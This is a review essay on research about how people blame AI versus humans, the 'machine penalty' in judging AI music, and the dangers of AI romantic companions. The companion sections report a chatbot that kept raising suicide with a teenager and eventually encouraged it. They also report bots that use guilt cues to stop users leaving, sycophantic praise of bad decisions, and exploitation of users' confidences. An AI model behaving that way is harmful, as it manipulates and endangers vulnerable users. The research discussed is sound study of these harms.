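Some of the 2022 scenarios, such as one with an automated judge, went beyond what machines could do at the time. In *How Do People Judge the Immorality of Artificial Intelligence Versus Humans*, Wilson, Stefanik and Shank (2022) used real encounters that participants in earlier research had reported, like those in *Exposed by AIs!*, and wrote nearly identical versions in which a human did the same thing. Participants judged the humans as more wrong, more intentional and more blameworthy than the AIs.

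In a second study, Wilson and colleagues showed some participants both the AI and human versions of a scenario before they rated one of them. This made no significant difference to their ratings. If people judged AIs leniently only because they hadn't thought to compare them with humans, seeing both versions should have changed the ratings, so people seem to think the leniency is justified. In their explanations, participants often said the AI was programmed and so did not act intentionally. They described the humans either as fully responsible or as having made an honest mistake.

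People in these studies blamed machines less than they blamed humans, although Shank's later work on the "machine penalty" describes people rating the same outcome lower when it comes from a machine.

### Human teammates of an AI

The 2019 experiment suggested that people blame a human less when that human is monitoring an AI. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, seem to have found the reverse. In four studies, 1,801 participants read about a bank team made up of one human and a teammate, who was either an AI or a second human. The team's loan decisions turned out to be discriminatory, falsified or otherwise faulty, and the story didn't indicate which member had made the mistake. Participants divided responsibility on a scale from 0 (all on the teammate) to 100 (all on the first human).

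People placed 7 to 14 points more responsibility on the human when the teammate was an AI. This happened even when they imagined themselves as the human, although people usually try to avoid blame. The scholar Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a related problem, in which the person nearest to a machine is given too much of the responsibility for its failures.

The two studies make different comparisons, so both can be right. In 2019, Shank's team compared a human monitoring an AI with a human deciding alone. The 2026 study compared a human who had an AI partner with one who had a human partner. As a hypothetical example, people might give 80 points of fault to a human who acts alone, 60 to one who works with an AI and 50 to one who works with another person. Working with an AI would then lower the fault by 20 points compared with acting alone, but raise it by 10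 compared with working with another person. The 2019 participants also knew that the human was only monitoring, while the bank employees in the 2026 study had an equal part in the work.

Nyilasy and colleagues attribute their result to autonomy. Participants saw the AI as less free to choose than a human teammate, and this accounted for about 44% of the shift in responsibility in the study that tested it. In a separate study, perceived mind explained none of the shift. That seems to conflict with the link Shank and DeSanti found between mind and wrongness, but the test favored autonomy because of how participants gave their ratings. They rated both autonomy and responsibility on scales that compared the two teammates, but rated mind for the teammate alone, and ratings in the same format are more likely to move together. Autonomy and mind also overlap, since describing Corion as autonomous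 made people see more mind in it.

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) used a story in which a user asks an AI to make money and the AI hacks into bank accounts. They varied how much the AI decided for itself. Participants rated the user's blame and the AI's blame on separate scales from 0 to 100.

| Who chose what | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
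|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal and the hacking | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| The user chose the goal, the AI chose the hacking | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The AI chose both | 49.4 | 73.2 |

Most of the blame went to whoever chose the harmful method. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made no difference, so blame doesn't simply rise with autonomy. People still held the human to a stricter standard. When Carro and Lagnado reversed the roles, so that an AI asked for money and a human decided to hack, the human received about 94 points of blame, 20 more than the AI did for the same decision.

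Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found no such double standard. In three studies, 628 people judged a human and a machine that each acted independently in driving, medicine or the military, and either followed or broke a norm. People blamed whichever broke the norm, and breaking it added about as much blame for a machine as for a human.

The machines in these stories were autonomous, which probably explains much of the difference from Shank's results. Shank's participants read about kiosks, home devices and software, which they thought could do little to change the outcome. Where a human and a machine share control, people again seem to blame the human more. In a study described in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, almost 5,000 people judged accidents where a driver and an intelligent car had both made mistakes, and they blamed the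 driver more.

Autonomy can't explain all the results, because the hacking AI also chose its own method and still received less blame than a human who did the same. Reversing the roles may also have made the human's decision to hack seem freer than the AI's, since a request for money from an AI puts little pressure on a person. None of these experiments varied autonomy, the kind of partner and the rating method together, so this explanation of why their results differ remains a hypothesis.

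### The company behind the AI

Scapegoating an AI would matter most if it protected companies, which have more control over the AI than the people who work with it do. Joo's *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (2024) tested whether people blame a company less when they see a mind in its AI. In the first study, 180 people read about violations based on real incidents and divided responsibility among the AI, the programmer, the company and the government. For each extra point of perceived mind on a 7-point scale, people assigned the AI 3.8 percentage points more of the responsibility and the company about 3 percentage points less.

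Joo then varied how much mind the AI seemed to have. In the second study, some participants read about an AI called Tay, a tall 30-year-old who likes hiking and has a dog, while others read about an unnamed program. This time participants rated each party's blame separately. They blamed Tay more than the program, but they didn't blame the company any less. The third study, with 101 people, described an AI that had shown violent videos to a small child. Participants again divided 100% of the blame among the parties, and giving the AI a personality raised its share and lowered the company's.

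If the shares of blame must add up to 100%, any extra blame for the AI has to come out of someone else's share. The method doesn't determine whose, so it is still interesting that the company received less blame and the programmer did not. But the evidence from the third study is weak, because both results were barely significant in one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction, and neither would have been significant in the usual two-tailed test. The company also still received more blame than the AI. Joo collected the data in early 2022, before ChatGPT, and people may react differently to a chatbot that shows a personality in conversation than to a program with an invented hobby.

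Blame can also spread across parties when participants rate each one separately. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped safety tests, participants blamed the user less but the AI about as much as before. Splitting the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out reduced the user's blame from 49.7 to 28.2, although the user did the same thing in both cases. A company might therefore reduce the blame on one party by describing a system as having more parts. But the developer was also another person to hold responsible, and participants rated the developer as a major cause of the harm.

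Courts can't hold an AI liable, so jurors who would blame one have to assign that fault to someone else. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 mock jurors to divide fault among a victim, an AI's user, the company that deployed it and the AI itself. About 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then told all the jurors that an AI is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again.

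In a case about a leaked manuscript, three jurors had each assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. When they divided the fault without the AI, one juror moved its whole share to the company. Another increased the other shares in proportion, to 12% for the victim, 47% for the company and 41% for the user. The third gave the victim 25%, the company 30% and the user 45%, which left the company with less fault than before.

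Of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, 73% shifted at least some of its share of the blame to the victim or the user. Much of this shift was proportional scaling, and only 27% shifted more than scaling would explain. Nguyen and colleagues also found almost no relationship between blaming the AI and seeing minds in the AI systems people use every day, though a juror's general view of AI may differ from their view of the AI in the case. Shifting blame to victims can cost them money, because American courts commonly reduce a victim's compensation by their share of the fault, and in some states any fault can bar compensation entirely.

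## AI music, AI companions and the ethics of AI romance

Shank treats the lower blame that machines often receive as part of a wider pattern. In *The Machine Penalty* (2025), he argued that people discount what an AI does compared with what a human does, even when the results are much the same. They give its advice less weight, value its art less and find its company less satisfying. The book also covers judgments of fairness, such as the belief that an AI can't be as biased as a person when turning down a loan.

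### The machine penalty

Shank attributes the penalty partly to people seeing AI as different from humans in appearance, identity, behavior, mind and essence, and partly to the situation. It arises when decisions are controllable, personal, important, subjective or moral. In an interview for Missouri S&T's *New psychology book examines how people compare AI versus humans* (2025), he said people expect AI to be better at objective tasks such as chess or data analysis, but often prefer a human's advice on food or careers.

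People may rate a machine lower than a human because they discount its acts, seeing good ones as less good and bad ones as less bad, or because they dislike machines. Suppose they rate a good act by a human at 4 and a bad one at −4. If they discount a machine's acts by a quarter, the ratings become 3 and −3, but if they like machines one point less, the ratings become 3 and −5. Only the bad act separates the two explanations. Shank's 2021 experiments on character fit a discount, because a dishonest AI seemed less dishonest than a dishonest person. But participants in his other 2021 study rated AIs as less good than humans in the same ordinary jobs, which looks more like dislike. Both may occur, so evidence of a penalty in one area doesn't show that the same process causes a penalty in another.

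Shank doesn't regard the penalty as good or bad in itself, or even as a prejudicial bias, because people can have sound reasons to prefer a human. He told Missouri S&T that when someone you care about paints you a picture, its value comes partly from your relationship with them, but if you care only about the finished picture, it shouldn't matter who or what made it. He does think people are biased when they ignore advice just because it came from a machine. An AI has never tasted food, for example, but it can draw on everything the internet has about taste. Shank said that even if there is nothing morally wrong with prejudice against machines, it benefits nobody. He had no quick fix, but thought the prejudice might fade as people realize that machines can do as well in the ways they care about.

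That reasoning works best for advice and art, where the person who discounts the machine is the one who loses out. If a bank manager trusts a loan program because he believes machines can't be biased, the rejected applicants suffer from the mistake.

### Music that people think an AI composed

Music is a good test of the penalty because researchers can play everyone the same recording and change only what they say about the composer. *AI composer bias* (Shank, Stefanik and colleagues, 2023) reports three studies and first appeared online in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT was released.

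| Study | Music | Why listeners thought an AI composed it | Effect on liking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Electronic and classical | They guessed | Lower for pieces they attributed to an AI |
| 2 | Electronic | The researchers told them | None found |
| 3 | Classical, chosen to sound human | The researchers told them | Lower |

The first study can't show that believing an AI wrote a piece made listeners like it less, because listeners who find a piece dull may decide that an AI wrote it. The other two avoid this problem because the researchers decided what each listener would believe. The team suspected that the label had no effect in the second study because electronic music already sounds as if an AI made it. The third study supported that idea. But neither of those studies varied both the genre and the label, so some other difference between the excerpts or the listeners could explain why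 only one found a drop in liking.

Shank's team used music by human composers. Stammer, Strauss and Knees (2025), in *Perception of AI-Generated Music*, used 76 instrumental tracks from Suno and Stable Audio, two services that generate music from a written description. They told one group of listeners that an AI had composed the tracks and another that the tracks came from movie soundtracks. They told a third group to expect both human and AI composers and to guess which was which. Each of the 178 participants rated 18 tracks.

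On a scale from 1 to 5, the average track scored 3.18 when presented as a soundtrack and 2.88 when presented as AI music. The drop did not depend on genre, though the tracks ranged from dubstep to swing. This counts against the explanation Shank's team gave, but not decisively, because the study left out classical music, the genre in which his team had found the effect.

The third group's average was 2.87, almost the same as for listeners who knew the music was AI-made. Perhaps merely suspecting AI lowers liking, or perhaps the word "soundtrack" raised it, since people may associate film music with skill and expense. A label such as "composed by a human" would have made a cleaner comparison.

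When Stammer and colleagues controlled for listeners' attitudes toward AI, personality and musical habits, the drop shrank to 0.21 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.071). They concluded that differences in attitude largely drove the effect, but the evidence for that is weak. The 95% confidence interval (−0.02 to 0.43) still included the original 0.30. Random assignment should also have made attitudes similar across the groups, and the team measured those attitudes only after the music, when the label could already have affected them. The study does establish that the music mattered more than the label, as Suno's tracks scored 0.59 points higher than Stable Audio's, about twice the original drop.

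Other recent results are mixed. PsyPost's *An AI label fails to trigger negative bias* reported a study in which an AI label did not lead people to judge pop music more harshly. The University of Dayton summarized three studies by Andrew Edelblum and Joshua Poe in which 88% of consumers said they preferred human-made music in the abstract. That preference disappeared within 60 seconds of listening, and people rated the same AI-generated song as highly as one labeled human-made. They were still 15% to 25% less willing to endorse it, which Poe attributed to their not wanting to be seen liking it.

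A liking score can also miss part of the experience. In *Is there a “mind” behind the music?* (2026), people imagined fewer and less engaging stories while listening when the researchers attributed the music to an AI, whether or not the attribution was true. This resembles Shank's painting example, because part of what listeners enjoy is the thought of someone making choices. They may need a label to have that thought. In *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments* (2026), Chang and Jing asked 71 people with musical training who had composed short melodies, and the answers were only very weakly associated with the truth.

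### Three concerns about AI romance

The stakes of Shank's research are highest in companionship, where he has worried less about people undervaluing AI than about them becoming too attached to it. In *Artificial Intimacy*, a short commentary, Shank, Koike and Loughnan (2025) described three dangers of AI romance, with AIs as "invasive suitors", "malicious advisers" and "tools of exploitation". They also called for psychological research on why and how people love machines.

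Shank's work on AI romance starts from an idea that resembles the older finding that people treat computers as social actors. In an article by the telecoms company Orange, Shank says that love for an AI doesn't require the AI to be capable of love, "only that we subjectively treat them as romantic partners". The dangers of these relationships therefore don't depend on whether the AI has a mind.

An AI that acts as an invasive suitor competes with human partners by offering what they can't. Users can choose and change its body and personality, and Shank described such a partner as always available, never judging and never leaving. In *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner*, Grohol (2026) suggested that users may start to see ordinary friction, such as a partner being tired or wanting something else, as a sign that something is wrong. Orange researcher Moustafa Zouinar cited a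 study in which 25% of AI companion users reported less interest in forming real-world romantic relationships. It would help to know how many reported more interest, and how many people who don't use AI companions also lose interest.

Shank also described these partners as "not insistent", which is too generous to some of them. According to Data & Society's *Social Snacks*, which draws on interviews with users, some companion bots use guilt or abandonment cues when a user tries to leave.

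The concern about malicious advisers is that people follow harmful advice because they trust the adviser. Shank explained how this could happen in his TEDx talk *The Harm of AI Romance*, on the program of an event that Missouri S&T scheduled for October 2025. He called AI companions "automatons" that sound human, "doppelgangers" that mirror the user's interests, "sycophants" that praise bad decisions as readily as good ones, and, metaphorically, "psychotics" that make up their own reality. A shared fantasy about what is real is much harder to check than an invented fact, which a user can compare with a source.

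Shank built the talk around Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide in February 2024 after ten months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot based on Daenerys from *Game of Thrones*. In Shank's account, Setzer's sleep, mood and friendships deteriorated as the relationship became romantic. The chatbot at first discouraged suicide, but it kept bringing the subject up and eventually encouraged him.

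The final messages that Shank quoted don't mention suicide. The chatbot asked Setzer to "come home", which would be harmless in most love stories but was dangerous here because, according to Shank, the chatbot had convinced Setzer that they could be together in an afterlife. A chatbot could do this without malice, although the commentary's wording suggests otherwise. This kind of harm is also harder to prevent because, as Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Technological folie à deux*, filters mostly catch openly harmful output and are poor at detecting a belief that builds up over a long conversation.

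Dohnány and colleagues tested part of this process by having one copy of GPT-4o-mini play a user with some degree of paranoia while another copy played the chatbot. Over 300 simulated conversations, the user and the chatbot increased each other's paranoia. But the researchers had instructed some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia, the model was already old by 2026, and no people took part. Dohnány and colleagues also cite a study in which people changed their answers to general knowledge questions more if they thought the chatbot was intelligent. Whether they thought it was conscious mattered less. If that also applies to personal advice, a chatbot could be a dangerous adviser even to someone who doesn't love it.

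When AI companions are tools of exploitation, someone else uses them to take advantage of the user's trust. Shank told Orange that an AI partner could collect sensitive information or prompt its user to buy particular products. Grohol observed that people tell AI companions things they have told neither their doctors nor their closest friends, under terms of service that few of them read. A companion can work as its maker intended and still exploit its user. Better advice from the companion wouldn't fix this, because the problem is who controls it and what they want from it.

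Shank's proposed remedies include audits, warnings, screening tools modeled on those for addiction and abusive relationships, and counseling to help people leave a harmful AI partner. In the TEDx talk he asked for better guardrails, understanding and personal choices. Better understanding may help less than he hopes. Some policies already require chatbots to remind users that they are not talking to a human, but the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Reminding People They’re Talking to Chatbots May Be Ineffective or Even Harmful* (2026) describes two researchers' argument that such reminders could increase distress in people who are already isolated. Their paper is also an opinion piece, so it is a reason to test the reminders before making them universal.

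### Loneliness and dependence

In July 2026 Shank discussed AI companions in a podcast episode titled "AI Companions Are Junk Food for Loneliness" (Missouri S&T, *Shank discusses AI companions, loneliness on podcast*, 2026). According to its subtitle, fast relationships "leave us emptier than before". This can be read as a prediction that a companion will relieve loneliness at first and increase it later.

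The evidence that AI companions can help people is fairly good. Grohol cites De Freitas and colleagues, who found significant reductions in loneliness across several studies of AI companions. Psychiatric Times (2026) described Harvard research that traced such relief to users feeling heard. Another team that Grohol cites followed users of a social chatbot, who knew they were talking to a machine, and found that their trust grew and their well-being improved over time. Grohol also argues that romantic chatbots may help people with social anxiety, a disability or a history of trauma by letting them practice setting boundaries or explore what they want without risking rejection.

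According to Dohnány and colleagues, two studies from OpenAI and MIT found that heavy chatbot use was associated with more loneliness, social isolation and emotional dependence, mostly because of a subset of the most isolated participants. Heavy use may have made those people lonelier, or their loneliness may have led to the heavy use. Both can happen to the same person, and an association alone can't show how much each contributed.

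The good and bad findings can both be true. Suppose 90 of 100 users feel one point less lonely on a 10-point scale and the other 10 feel four points lonelier. A study would report an average benefit of half a point, while a clinic might see only the 10 who got lonelier. A review of the research, *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* (2026), classed the evidence that companions reduce loneliness as emerging. It treated dependence and the displacement of human contact as documented in some groups, but found no measure of how much dependence or displacement companions cause in the population as a whole.

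The junk food comparison is therefore unproven for most users, though it's a reasonable worry about people who use a companion instead of human contact. Grohol cites a review of loneliness and internet use in which online contact helped some people reconnect with others but deepened the isolation of those who used it to avoid human company. The amount of time someone spends with a companion may therefore be a poor guide to harm unless we also know whether they use it to practice for human contact or to avoid it.

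### Why people become attached despite the penalty

Some people fall in love with an AI, even if people find an AI's company less satisfying than a human's. *Human 2.0?* (2026) cites an estimate that about half of the users of Replika, a companion app, report a romantic relationship with the character they created. Many of them presumably chose the app because they wanted a relationship like this, so the figure can't be applied to the public.

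A person can value every conversation with an AI less than the same conversation with a human and still come to depend on the AI. This is partly because the penalty compares an AI with a human who does the same thing, and lonely people often don't have that choice. Suppose an hour's conversation is worth 10 to someone when it is with a friend and 6 when it is with an AI. The person would choose the friend every time, but at two in the morning, when no friend is awake, the choice is between 6 and nothing. Over a week, ten hours with the AI would also add up to more than two hours with the friend.

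AI companions also differ from people in being available at any hour and asking for nothing back. An experiment that holds the conversation constant removes those attractions, which would explain how Shank can be right about both the penalty and the danger of the ideal partner.

The penalty may also weaken with use. In the Dayton studies, the preference for human-made music disappeared within a minute of listening, and people may use a companion for months. Shank expects the penalty to fade when people find that a machine gives them what they care about. *The imaginary nature of human-AI relationships* (2026) notes that emotional bonds may persist and deepen even in users who understand that they are talking to a computer program. However, listening to a song requires much less of a person than a relationship does, and people who stay with a companion for months may never have penalized it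 much.

An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by giving new and long-term users the same supportive messages and telling half of each group that a person wrote them. If use reduces the penalty, new users who stay should show a smaller penalty after a few months than at the start. If the difference comes from who stays, their penalty should have been small from the beginning.

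Sandra Langeslag and Necdet Gürkan at the University of Missouri–St. Louis (2026) received $100,000 from OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in the results, to study people who fall in love with AI. They plan to test whether deliberate strategies can strengthen or weaken those feelings. If people can learn to weaken them, the counseling that Shank proposes could start with those strategies.
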